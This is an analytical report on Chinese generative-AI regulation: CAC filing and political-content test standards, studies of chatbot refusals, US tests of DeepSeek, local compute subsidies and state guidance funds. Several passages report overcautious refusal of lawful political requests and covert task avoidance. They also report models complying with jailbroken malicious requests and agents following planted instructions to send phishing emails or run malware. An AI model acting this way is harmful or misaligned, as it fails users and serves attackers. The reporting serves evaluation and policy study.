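The CAC cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The pace rose during the year, from 48 in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) to 133 in September and October. The filing requirement has evidently not stopped companies from launching many products, though it may have delayed or discouraged others.

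ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these totals do not count models or companies. They also do not measure strictness, because the CAC's notices list the services that cleared the procedure but not how many applications it refused or companies withdrew.

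## How models are tested for political content, and what the tests leave out

Before a company files a chatbot with the CAC, it has to test the chatbot's answers and write a report on the results. The test comes from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003, and from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and its pass marks barely changed from those in TC260-003.

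The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so the law does not directly oblige anyone to follow it. But the drafters wrote it to support filing, and a company that wants clearance has little reason to invent its own test. CSET says it is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. Under TC260-003, a company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report.

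### The list of 31 risks

Both documents use the same list of 31 risks, in five groups, to define an unacceptable answer. The last three columns give the minimum number of keywords and questions a company should prepare for each risk.

| Group, in official order | Risks | Examples | Keywords | Test questions | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
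| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | None | 20 | None |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or industrial control | None | 20 | None |

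The first group also covers the promotion of ethnic hatred, and it ends with a catch-all for any other content that Chinese law prohibits.

The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week. The main bank of test questions needs at least 2,000, with monthly updates. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so each company chooses the topics of most of the keywords and many of the questions.

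The company also writes two test banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot must refuse to answer and one of questions it must answer. The second bank has at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused to discuss China would therefore fail. Officials probably want it to give the approved account of these subjects.

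### Whether a chatbot passes

Suppose a company is testing a text chatbot. Staff read its answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from the main bank, and software checks its answers to another 1,000. The company then tests it on 300 questions drawn from each of the two refusal banks. The scores below are invented, but the pass marks come from GB/T 45654.

| Check | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
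|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by staff | At least 900 of 1,000 | 932 | 921 | 927 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 918 | 909 | 915 |
| Refuses what it must refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 291 | 282 | 288 |
| Refuses what it must answer | At most 15 of 300 | 24 | 9 | 12 |
| Result | | Fails | Fails | Passes |

On the first attempt, the chatbot is too cautious. The company retrains it to answer more questions about China, but the second version also answers 18 questions it should refuse, three more than the standard allows. The third version passes, provided the company's written rules, technical measures and content labels also comply.

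The pass marks apply to the whole list, not to each risk. If the main bank holds 2,000 questions and only the minimum 50 concern subversion, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5 per cent. The refusal test has the same weakness. About 12 of its 300 questions would concern subversion, and a chatbot that answered all of them instead of refusing could still score 96 per cent.

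Regulators are unlikely to accept a chatbot that handles political content poorly, whatever its average score. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. Such audits can catch problems with political content that an average score hides.

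### Deception, self-replication and weapons

TC260-003 mentions catastrophic risks in one sentence of its general provisions. It tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also tells them to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The older standard sets no pass mark for these risks, because the sentence naming them is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A company therefore doesn't have to write any test questions about pathogens or check whether its model can copy itself to another server. The newer standard, GB/T 45654, leaves the sentence out altogether. The drafters gave no reason. They may have thought that a general warning did not belong in a standard made up of items for an assessor to check. Other official documents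 have continued to name such risks.

A company could still include weapons under a broader heading, such as terrorism, harm to health or content that the law prohibits. But if five questions in a bank of 2,000 were about weapons, the model could answer all five in full and its score would hardly change. The checks on training data would not help much either, because an ordinary virology paper contains none of the 31 risks.

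GB/T 45654 requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, the rule would require a service to answer a question about growing a virus if the question looked like ordinary laboratory work, even though a developer worried about pandemics might prefer to refuse.

Some provisions protect the system itself. Companies must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), watch for attacks through user input, prepare emergency measures and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it for users. These are sensible precautions against hackers and data leaks, but they don't measure what the model could help someone do.

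### Filters, training and downloaded weights

Companies apply the controls at three stages, starting with the training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, a company samples it and may not use it if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. The company samples the source again after collection and filters all the data before training. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items, of which 96 per cent must be clean, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass. TC260-003 also bans any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules.

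These limits allow some forbidden material, since up to 160 items in a sample of 4,000 may fail. Both documents also permit foreign data in a "reasonable" mix with domestic data. Dyos (2025) reports in *Fortune* that, in one case, DeepSeek's chatbot changed the subject when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown but answered a differently worded question accurately, so the model had evidently learned about the event.

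In the second stage, the developer trains the model with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. People label the examples, and at least one reviewer approves each label. Developers may also retrain the model against their own bank of test questions.

The third stage applies to the finished service. Keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check what users type, and staff monitor the answers. Under TC260-003, companies should act against a user, for example by suspending service, after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. GB/T 45654 lets each company choose and announce its own threshold. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found controls on single answers, whole conversations and user accounts. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

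Someone abroad who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not these outer filters, which remain in China. The weights keep the effects of the first two stages. The official test encourages developers to build political controls into the weights, because both documents define a model's output as what it produces before any further processing. A company that relied entirely on an outer filter could fail the main test.

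It is harder to establish how much political control remains after someone downloads a model. Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) that two small open-weight models refused 37 per cent of political requests about China and 22 per cent of the same requests about other countries. But one of the two was Meta's Llama, an American model, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the software around them. A user with enough skill and computing power can also retrain the weights. Protections against misuse can be lost in the same ways. For example, if a company blocks weapons questions only with a filter outside the model, anyone who downloads the model gets it without that filter.

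### Studies of political refusals

In 2023 and 2025, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the foreign models refused more than 3 per cent. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models in that part of the study.

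Chinese training data explains only part of this. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss openly, as one would expect if developers were training for both official refusal banks. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 Measures, refused least. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins may also explain this, and that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

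Liu and colleagues used a stricter design, in which they wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Each request had versions about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests about China, 24 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about the invented place. For example, the Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese city and pointed to official channels.

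The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the request supported the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in its favour, compared with 24 per cent of requests to write something favourable. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly removed posts that might bring people together but left much criticism online. The filing rules single out services with "the capacity for social mobilisation", apparently for the same reason.

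The models still refused 42 per cent of requests that only criticised a government, though not because they confused criticism with organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that cooperated fully recognised criticism as harmless, rather than as organising, 95 per cent of the time. Developers may be being cautious, since a forbidden answer can harm them more than an unnecessary refusal.

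Counting refusals can mislead in both directions. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English, so counting only open refusals would make the models look more helpful than they were. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures, but it notes that some apparent refusals came from models that did not recognise the person.

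American models have political sensitivities too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models refused 23 per cent of requests about China and almost none about other places. According to the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated summary of other research, major American models often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic leaders. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests. Chinese models were more cautious about the political ones than American models were, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when two of the American models were excluded. The evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case is much stronger than the evidence that they are more cautious about politics in general.

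### Compliance with malicious requests

A model can follow the Party's line closely and still help users commit crimes. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested for both. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American ones.

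DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When the testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also ran simulations in which an attacker planted instructions to divert agents from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware.

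The 94 per cent figure covers malicious requests in general, so it does not measure how DeepSeek would handle requests about biological weapons in particular. Compliance also does not guarantee useful help, because a model may agree to a request and then give a wrong or incomplete answer. Still, DeepSeek had operated under TC260-003 for more than a year, and the political test evidently had not produced strong general safeguards.

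CAISI has an interest in this comparison. Its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI, and the Trump administration ordered it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, the evaluation described Chinese models as "adversary AI". CAISI's interest is a reason to want independent tests, especially of the narratives, because evaluators have to judge what counts as misleading.

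Academic work gives some support to the finding on weak safeguards. Liu and colleagues took a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian abuses, such as rigging elections, and ran an automated search for other ways to get the same help. The search succeeded for 74.5 per cent of the English requests that the Chinese models had first refused. Claude and Gemini resisted it much better. The results are preliminary and don't cover biological or cyber attacks, but they cover newer models than CAISI's 2025 evaluation did and come from researchers outside the US government. They also show that a high refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a safeguard withstands someone determined to get past it.

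DeepSeek did not immediately respond when *Fortune* asked for comment on earlier safety tests in February 2025, Dyos reported. The company knows the Chinese test well because it helped draft GB/T 45654.

Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. In 2026, NIST called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. On one set of hacking exercises, DeepSeek V4 solved about 32 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores measure hacking skill, not how often a model would refuse to help an attacker.

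## Local subsidies and compute vouchers, 2023 to 2026

Cities and provinces pay companies to build and use the kind of models that the CAC regulates. Their main tool is the compute voucher, a subsidy for renting computing power. *Revolutionising AI and High Performance Computing* (OpenGov Asia, August 2023) describes what it calls China's first such scheme, in Chengdu. The city offered up to 10 million yuan a year to universities, research bodies, small technology companies and computing brokers, for use at two local computing centres.

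Local governments probably introduced compute vouchers partly because computing was expensive. China has long been short of advanced chips, as the 2017 plan acknowledged, and small companies are the least able to pay for scarce ones. Vouchers affect which companies can afford to rent chips and whose chips they rent, though they don't add to the supply. In the coastal city of Wenzhou, 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) sets the usual subsidy at up to 30 per cent for home-grown computing power and up to 10 per cent for any other.

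Cities also wanted customers for their data centres. In 2024 Xiamen's city government called for better use of its computing resources in the same notice that offered subsidies of up to 50 million yuan a year. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, described its 2025 subsidy as a way to "absorb" computing power. Chinese officials use the same word for surplus electricity. Computing power can be in surplus and in short supply at the same time, because ordinary servers are of little use to a company training a large model.

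Applicants normally have to register or operate in the place that pays, so vouchers are also a way for local governments to attract companies in the competition that followed the 2017 plan.

### A voucher from application to payment

Shenzhen calls its version a "training voucher". The city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局, 2025) issues it to local companies, universities and research institutes. An applicant must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on AI computing from a provider on the bureau's list, and use it to train a large model or check the results of training. The voucher covers up to half the contract, or up to 60 per cent if the company registered less than a year ago. No applicant can receive more than 10 million yuan a year, up from 3 million in the 2024 scheme.

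The applicant signs a contract with the provider, then uploads the contract with its own accounts and tax records. The bureau checks the documents, publishes the proposed awards for comment and issues the vouchers, normally within 60 working days. Applications for the second round of 2025 were open from 10 October to 10 November.

The company uses the voucher to pay part of its bill. Under the bureau's 2026 payment guide, the provider can redeem the voucher for the city's share only after delivering the service, and must submit invoices, bank records and evidence of what the training produced.

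For a bill *B* of at least 500,000 yuan and a maximum rate *r*, the largest possible voucher is *rB* or 10 million yuan, whichever is smaller. This table applies Shenzhen's rates and cap to hypothetical bills.

| Customer | Bill | Rate × bill | Largest voucher | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any company | 0.4m yuan | Below the minimum | None | 0.4m yuan |
| Three-year-old company | 12m yuan | 50% = 6m yuan | 6m yuan | 6m yuan |
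| Company in its first year | 12m yuan | 60% = 7.2m yuan | 7.2m yuan | 4.8m yuan |
| Three-year-old company | 30m yuan | 50% = 15m yuan | 10m yuan | 20m yuan |

The city bases its payment on the final bill. If the three-year-old company's 12 million yuan contract ended up costing only 9 million, the city would pay at most 4.5 million.

An established company pays full price for any further computing once its bill passes 20 million yuan. The voucher can halve computing costs for a start-up or a university laboratory, but it makes little difference to a company training a frontier model.

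### Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing and Chengdu

Shanghai's measures of July 2025 set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, 300 million for model vouchers and 100 million for training-data vouchers. Model vouchers repay part of what a company spends on using someone else's model, and data vouchers repay part of what it spends on text, images and other material to train its own.

| Place | Compute | Models |
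|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Up to 30% of rent from the city; up to 100% for a year with district help, with priority for young and small companies | Up to 50% of the contract; cap 5m yuan |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%, or 60% for new companies; cap 10m yuan | Up to 30% of fees; cap normally 1m yuan, at most 2m |
| Beijing | Up to 10%, 20% or 50%, depending on the project; caps from 0.3m to 30m yuan | In 2024, up to 50% of API fees or 20% of the price of a privately installed model; cap 5m yuan |
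| Chengdu High-tech Zone | Rate varies by tier; cap 5m yuan | Grants for developing very large models: 30% of costs, cap 30m yuan |

The Chengdu figures come from Laoyaoba, a trade news site. It reported a budget of 100 million yuan for compute vouchers in this one zone, ten times what the whole city had announced in 2023.

Beijing has changed its scheme the most. In 2024 it repaid up to 20 per cent of a company's computing contract, capped at 2 million yuan a year. The 2025 round was for large projects, with minimum contracts of 20 million or 80 million yuan. The 2026 rules offer the most, up to half the bill, capped at 30 million yuan, to a group of research institutes working on subjects such as robots, agents and AI for science.

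Shanghai and Shenzhen repay up to 30 per cent of the cost of training data, capped at 5 million yuan in Shanghai and 2 million yuan in Shenzhen. 深圳市政务服务和数据管理局's *2026年深圳市人工智能语料券专项资金申报指南* (2026) requires companies to buy the data through a government-approved exchange and supply a report on its legal compliance. Shenzhen also pays companies up to 1 million yuan for opening their own data to others. The inland province of Jiangxi has a single set of rules for compute and data vouchers.

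The newest schemes pay subsidies faster. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, launched a platform that applies subsidies of up to 65 per cent for AI models at the time of purchase. The launch took place at a conference on "one-person companies", in which a single founder relies on AI for much of the work. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026) describes a plan to open more than ten communities for such companies by the end of 2027.

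### Cash awards and office rent

Local governments also reward companies for finished products. According to China Daily (2025), Guizhou province offered one-time awards of up to 5 million yuan for applications of large models. Shenzhen's 2026 rules on AI subsidies, in force since 1 May, repay 30 per cent of what a company invests in a demonstration project that others could copy, up to 10 million yuan for the most advanced. Makers of AI robots can receive 5 per cent of their sales, up to 3 million yuan. Shanghai offers the same percentage, up to 5 million yuan.

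Rent relief usually depends on a company staying in the building. Qianhai, a special zone in Shenzhen, pays AI companies 60 yuan per square metre a month for three years, capped at half the rent and 3 million yuan a year. A company with a 1,000-square-metre office could save 720,000 yuan a year. Shanghai offers qualifying teams of entrepreneurs reduced or free rent for six months to three years, or a one-time payment towards setup costs. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, also proposes in its AI measures to explore giving companies computing power in exchange for shares.

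### Take-up, idle capacity and duplication

The budgets are upper limits, so they are a poor guide to how much companies have claimed. Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024) put the city's support for developing and training models at up to 500 million yuan a year. If all of that went into training vouchers, it would fund 50 vouchers of the maximum value. Shanghai's 600 million yuan would subsidise 2 billion yuan of rentals at the 30 per cent rate.

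Changes to the rules are weak evidence about demand. In 2026 Shenzhen halved the minimum spending for a model voucher to 500,000 yuan and dropped the expert review of applications. The city said it wanted to target smaller companies better and make the scheme easier to use, which suggests that the earlier rules had kept some of them out.

Even full take-up would not prove that vouchers work, because a company may claim one for computing it would have rented anyway. Shenzhen and Beijing both subsidise contracts that companies have already signed, which makes this more likely. Measuring the effect would require comparing companies just above and just below a threshold, such as Shenzhen's minimum bill.

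Some local governments subsidise both the supply of computing and its customers. Yuzhong pays up to 2 million yuan towards a new computing project and also subsidises customers. Quanzhou's measures of December 2025 cover 5 per cent of the cost of a large new computing centre and 30 per cent of a company's rental bill. In June 2026 Chongqing's city government set a target of 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), while also calling for much better use of its general-purpose computing. A city with full data centres would have little reason to subsidise customers, so these policies are indirect evidence of idle capacity. They don't show how much capacity is idle, or whether the idle machines could train a modern model.

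The same tools have spread to cities of very different sizes. A draft that Zhuhai published in March 2025 proposed up to 500 million yuan for compute vouchers, as much as the far larger Shenzhen budgeted for a year of model development and training. Wenzhou and Quanzhou cap their compute subsidies at 500,000 and 300,000 yuan per company, which may help a factory try out AI but will not build a local AI industry. The central government has encouraged the spread by recommending compute vouchers to local governments in MIIT's 2026 plan for manufacturing.

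A city that copies another's voucher scheme is not necessarily wasting money, because a manufacturer in Quanzhou may need cheap computing as much as one in Shenzhen does. The waste is clearer when several cities build data centres for the same customers, or when a city pays a company to move an office there from another city, which benefits the company but gives the country no more AI.

### Payments for filing with the CAC

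Several local governments pay companies for completing a filing. Under a December 2025 policy, Chongqing gives a company 500,000 yuan for its first CAC filing of a generative AI model. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 1 million yuan for a first model filing and up to 200,000 yuan for an algorithm filing, according to Laoyaoba. Longgang offers 2 million yuan for each of the first ten high-performing models that complete the national procedure.

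Other places make filing a condition of support. Shenzhen's model vouchers cover only models filed with the CAC, as did Beijing's in 2024. 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) sets the same condition for E-Town's vouchers. Zhuhai's draft proposed raising the compute subsidy from 50 to 60 per cent for companies with a generative AI or deep synthesis filing.

These rules tie public money to political compliance, because a company has to test its chatbot for forbidden content before it can file. They also extend the CAC's influence to business customers. A manufacturer that uses AI only internally does not have to file under the Interim Measures, but it loses the discount if it chooses a model the CAC has not cleared.

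Beijing's 2026 compute rules may go further. One type of subsidy is only for models filed or registered since 1 January, but the list of required documents includes proof of filing or registration for all applicants. Read literally, this requirement would cover research institutes whose models the public cannot use and which the Interim Measures exempt.

Local officials may care more about proof that a product exists than about politics. A filing number is easy to check, and the national total is public. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total, as an achievement. Guangzhou's industry bureau publishes a guide to the procedure for companies. The bonuses probably persuade few companies to obey a law that already binds them, but they may encourage some to launch a public model they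 would not otherwise have launched. Local subsidies could therefore explain part of the rapid growth in filings.

Not all of these subsidies require a filing. Shenzhen's training voucher does not, and neither does Shanghai's 2026 application notice, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Shanghai instead asks users of model vouchers to promise that their use of the model will not endanger national security, public security or the public interest.

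### Safety conditions

Neither the current voucher rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen nor Beijing's 2026 compute rules make payment depend on a test for catastrophic risk. Beijing does refuse to subsidise computing hardware that national authorities have called insecure or advised against.

Shenzhen's subsidy rules come closest to requiring a safety review. If a project raises questions of scientific ethics or safety, applicants must follow national law and ethical standards and submit any approval or ethics review that these require. The 2025 application guide lists clinical, biological, information and ecological projects as examples, and the 2026 payment guide adds AI. The clause creates no test of its own, but if Beijing made safety reviews compulsory for dangerous models, Shenzhen could withhold money from companies that had not passed one.

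Shanghai directly subsidizes platforms for purposes such as testing and the "safety governance" of frontier AI, paying up to half the cost, with a cap of 20 million yuan. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the money could go to research on loss of control, to cybersecurity or to content filters. Developers can receive compute vouchers without using these platforms.

To prevent fraud, Shanghai also collects detailed records of how companies use the computing power it subsidises. On its form, companies report the size of each model, the amount of training data, the type and number of chips, and when each run started and ended, to the second. In the sample entry, a company rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 88.46 per cent of the time it paid for. A regulator watching for dangerous models would want much the same information, but Shanghai gets it only from companies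 that apply for money, and only after they have used the chips.

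## State guidance funds and the National AI Industry Investment Fund

Chinese governments buy shares in companies mostly through guidance funds, which they set up with public money to draw in other capital and steer it to industries the state favours. Unlike issuing a compute voucher, buying shares gives a government part ownership of the company, so it profits when the company grows and may get a vote in how the company is run.

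The state's share of technology finance grew as other investors withdrew. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to roughly 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Private Chinese investment also shrank after new rules on wealth-management products and the crackdown on technology companies. In 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of the new money committed to venture funds. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state's share of commitments in the broader private-equity market rose from just under 79 per cent in 2021 to more than 90 per cent in 2025.

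### How a guidance fund works

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a CSET study by Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) that draws on hundreds of Chinese documents, describes how the funds usually work. A ministry, province or city creates the fund, sets a target size and typically contributes 20 to 30 per cent of the money. It tries to raise the rest from outside investors, whose money Chinese officials call "social capital". Many of these investors are state-owned companies and state-run banks.

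Most guidance funds are limited partnerships. The government and outside investors are the limited partners, who put up the money and share the profits or losses. A general partner runs the fund and chooses its investments. It may be a body set up by the government, a state-owned investment company or a private firm. Officials and the expert committees they appoint also influence the choices, more in some funds than in others. To attract outside investors, the government may give up its own interest payments or agree to cover their losses.

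Some funds buy shares in companies directly. Others invest in sub-funds, each with its own manager and outside investors, and the sub-funds choose the companies. This lets officials use the knowledge of professional investors, but it means officials are less directly involved with the companies they fund.

Local governments usually want the money invested locally. Under a reinvestment rule, the fund manager must invest an agreed sum in local companies, often a multiple of what the government paid in. If a city puts 200 million yuan into a sub-fund of 1 billion yuan and sets the multiple at 1.5, the manager must invest 300 million yuan in that city, even if the best companies are elsewhere.

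### From the announced size to the money invested

One of CSET's examples comes from Zhejiang province. A provincial fund was to invest 1 billion yuan and persuade cities, counties and outside investors to add the other 9 billion for a fund to develop specialised towns. If a government pays in *G* and this is to be a share *s* of the fund, the announced size *T* is:

*T* = *G* / *s* = 1 billion / 0.1 = 10 billion yuan

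The formula gives the fund's size only if the other investors contribute, and often they do not. In early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised only 4.76 trillion, or 43 per cent. Luong and colleagues also found that much of the money raised never reached any project. This table estimates the effect of both shortfalls on Zhejiang's plan. It applies the national average to the money raised, and the last two rows use invented percentages.

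| Stage | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Province's contribution | 1bn yuan | The plan |
| Announced size | 10bn yuan | The plan |
| Money raised | 4.3bn yuan | National average of 43% in 2020 |
| Money invested | 2.6bn yuan | If the manager invests 60% of it |
| Private money invested | 0.5bn yuan | If a fifth of it is private |

In this example, a fund announced at 10 billion yuan invests about a quarter of that, and the province's 1 billion yuan attracts about 500 million yuan of private investment.

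National totals are also uncertain. When one guidance fund invests in another, adding up their sizes counts the same money twice. Data providers disagree about what to include. For June 2019, The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China* gives one count of 1,686 funds with 4 trillion yuan and another of 1,311 funds with 2 trillion.

More recent announcements follow the same pattern. According to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, the head of the NDRC presented a national venture capital fund in March 2025 that would bring in $138 billion, or about 1 trillion yuan. Wang reports that the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched a fund of 100 billion yuan less than a year after the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Its three regional sub-funds have signed more than 25 deals in AI, chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and other fields.

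Guangzhou launched a 20-billion-yuan AI fund in April 2026. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* reports that the city will supply at most 35 per cent, and the city and its districts together at most 40 per cent, so at least 12 billion yuan must come from other investors. The first three sub-funds will have between 500 million and 3 billion yuan each, or at most 9 billion in total. Guangzhou's state-owned companies already oversee more than 500 funds, nearly 200 of which prioritise AI. If those companies supply most of the 12 billion, the new fund will mainly reallocate public money.

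### Buyback clauses

Many Chinese investment contracts protect the investor with a buyback clause. If the company misses an agreed target, usually a stock market listing by a certain date, the company or its founder must buy back the investor's shares with interest. For example, a fund that invested 50 million yuan at 8 per cent simple interest could demand 70 million after five years. Managers of public money have a particular reason to want this protection, because their superiors may blame them for losing state assets.

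Investors now use these buyback clauses far more often, because the economy is weaker and fewer companies can go public. According to Caixin Global's *Why China’s venture capital buyback safety net is fraying* (2026), a 2024 analysis found that courts sided with investors in over 80 per cent of disputes, but few investors recovered the full amount. One obstacle is that a company must formally reduce its capital before it can pay. ECGI's *Redemption rights in Chinese VC deals* explains that this requires the company to notify its creditors, which typically takes 45 days, and to get approval from its shareholders, including founders who may not want to cooperate.

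Courts enforce the clauses more readily against founders. More than 90 per cent of the lawsuits name the founder as well as the company, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), and many of these founders face frozen assets, travel restrictions and a place on the national credit blacklist. This risk gives founders a strong personal reason to launch products and list their companies on time. A founder who delayed a model for several months because it seemed dangerous could miss the deadline and owe the money himself.

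### What the funds have achieved

Luong and colleagues concluded that most guidance funds fall short of their goals. They found too many funds, poor management, and money wasted on illicit or nonstrategic activities. The funds often avoided the young companies they were meant to help, and some may have driven out private investors. But they also found a smaller group of disciplined funds that raised money and invested it successfully, especially where officials tolerated some risk and left decisions to professionals. They rated guidance funds above older kinds of subsidy, which also suffered from waste and corruption.

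Research on AI companies is more favourable to government funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared government venture funds with private ones. Government funds invested in more parts of the country and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, but these companies then grew faster than those private funds chose. Private funds also tended to follow government funds, especially when a company's home-town government had invested directly in a weak-looking company. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, adds that 71 per cent of AI companies with both kinds of funding received government money first.

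Beraja and colleagues think that local officials know things about local companies that distant investors cannot easily learn, so the officials' investment acts as a signal to those investors. That would explain why the home-town effect is strongest for companies with little track record. But a company that starts with almost no software can also double its output more easily than an established one. Private investors may also follow the state because they expect it to bring contracts or rescue the company, whether or not the officials chose well. The Stanford summary says it is unclear whether the results justify the cost.

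The two studies conflict less than they appear to. CSET studied guidance funds in every industry, mainly through official documents, audits and interviews from 2014 to 2020, while Beraja and colleagues compared investors within AI. State funds can waste a great deal of money overall and still help some AI companies that private investors would have missed.

### Losses, corruption and the 2025 rules

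Critics of state investment often point to the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Since 2014 it has paid for much of China's effort to make its own chips. Its first phase had 138.7 billion yuan and invested in companies such as the chipmaker SMIC and the memory producer YMTC. A second phase of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund. The Asset's *China US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* notes that critics cite "widespread corruption and financial waste" in the state's chip funds, but argues that China has since changed how it invests.

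Losses in AI are harder to measure. Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years, but many of them may never have received state money, so the figure does not measure public losses. She also argues that the apparent bubble may be industrial policy at work, because Beijing built strong solar panel and electric car industries by investing heavily in much the same way. Her comparison is reasonable, but it does not show that AI will turn out as well.

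The State Council's General Office addressed several of these problems in January 2025, in its Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds. It told governments not to create funds to lure companies to their area, encouraged them to lower or abolish reinvestment requirements, and restricted new county-level funds. It also told officials to judge a fund by its overall results and not to penalise managers for a loss on one project or in one year.

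This last change could weaken the case for buyback clauses, since a manager who is allowed to lose money on some companies has less need to pursue every founder for repayment. But funds still face pressure to make returns. Guangzhou's AI fund, launched fifteen months later, has a minimum return of 4 per cent a year.

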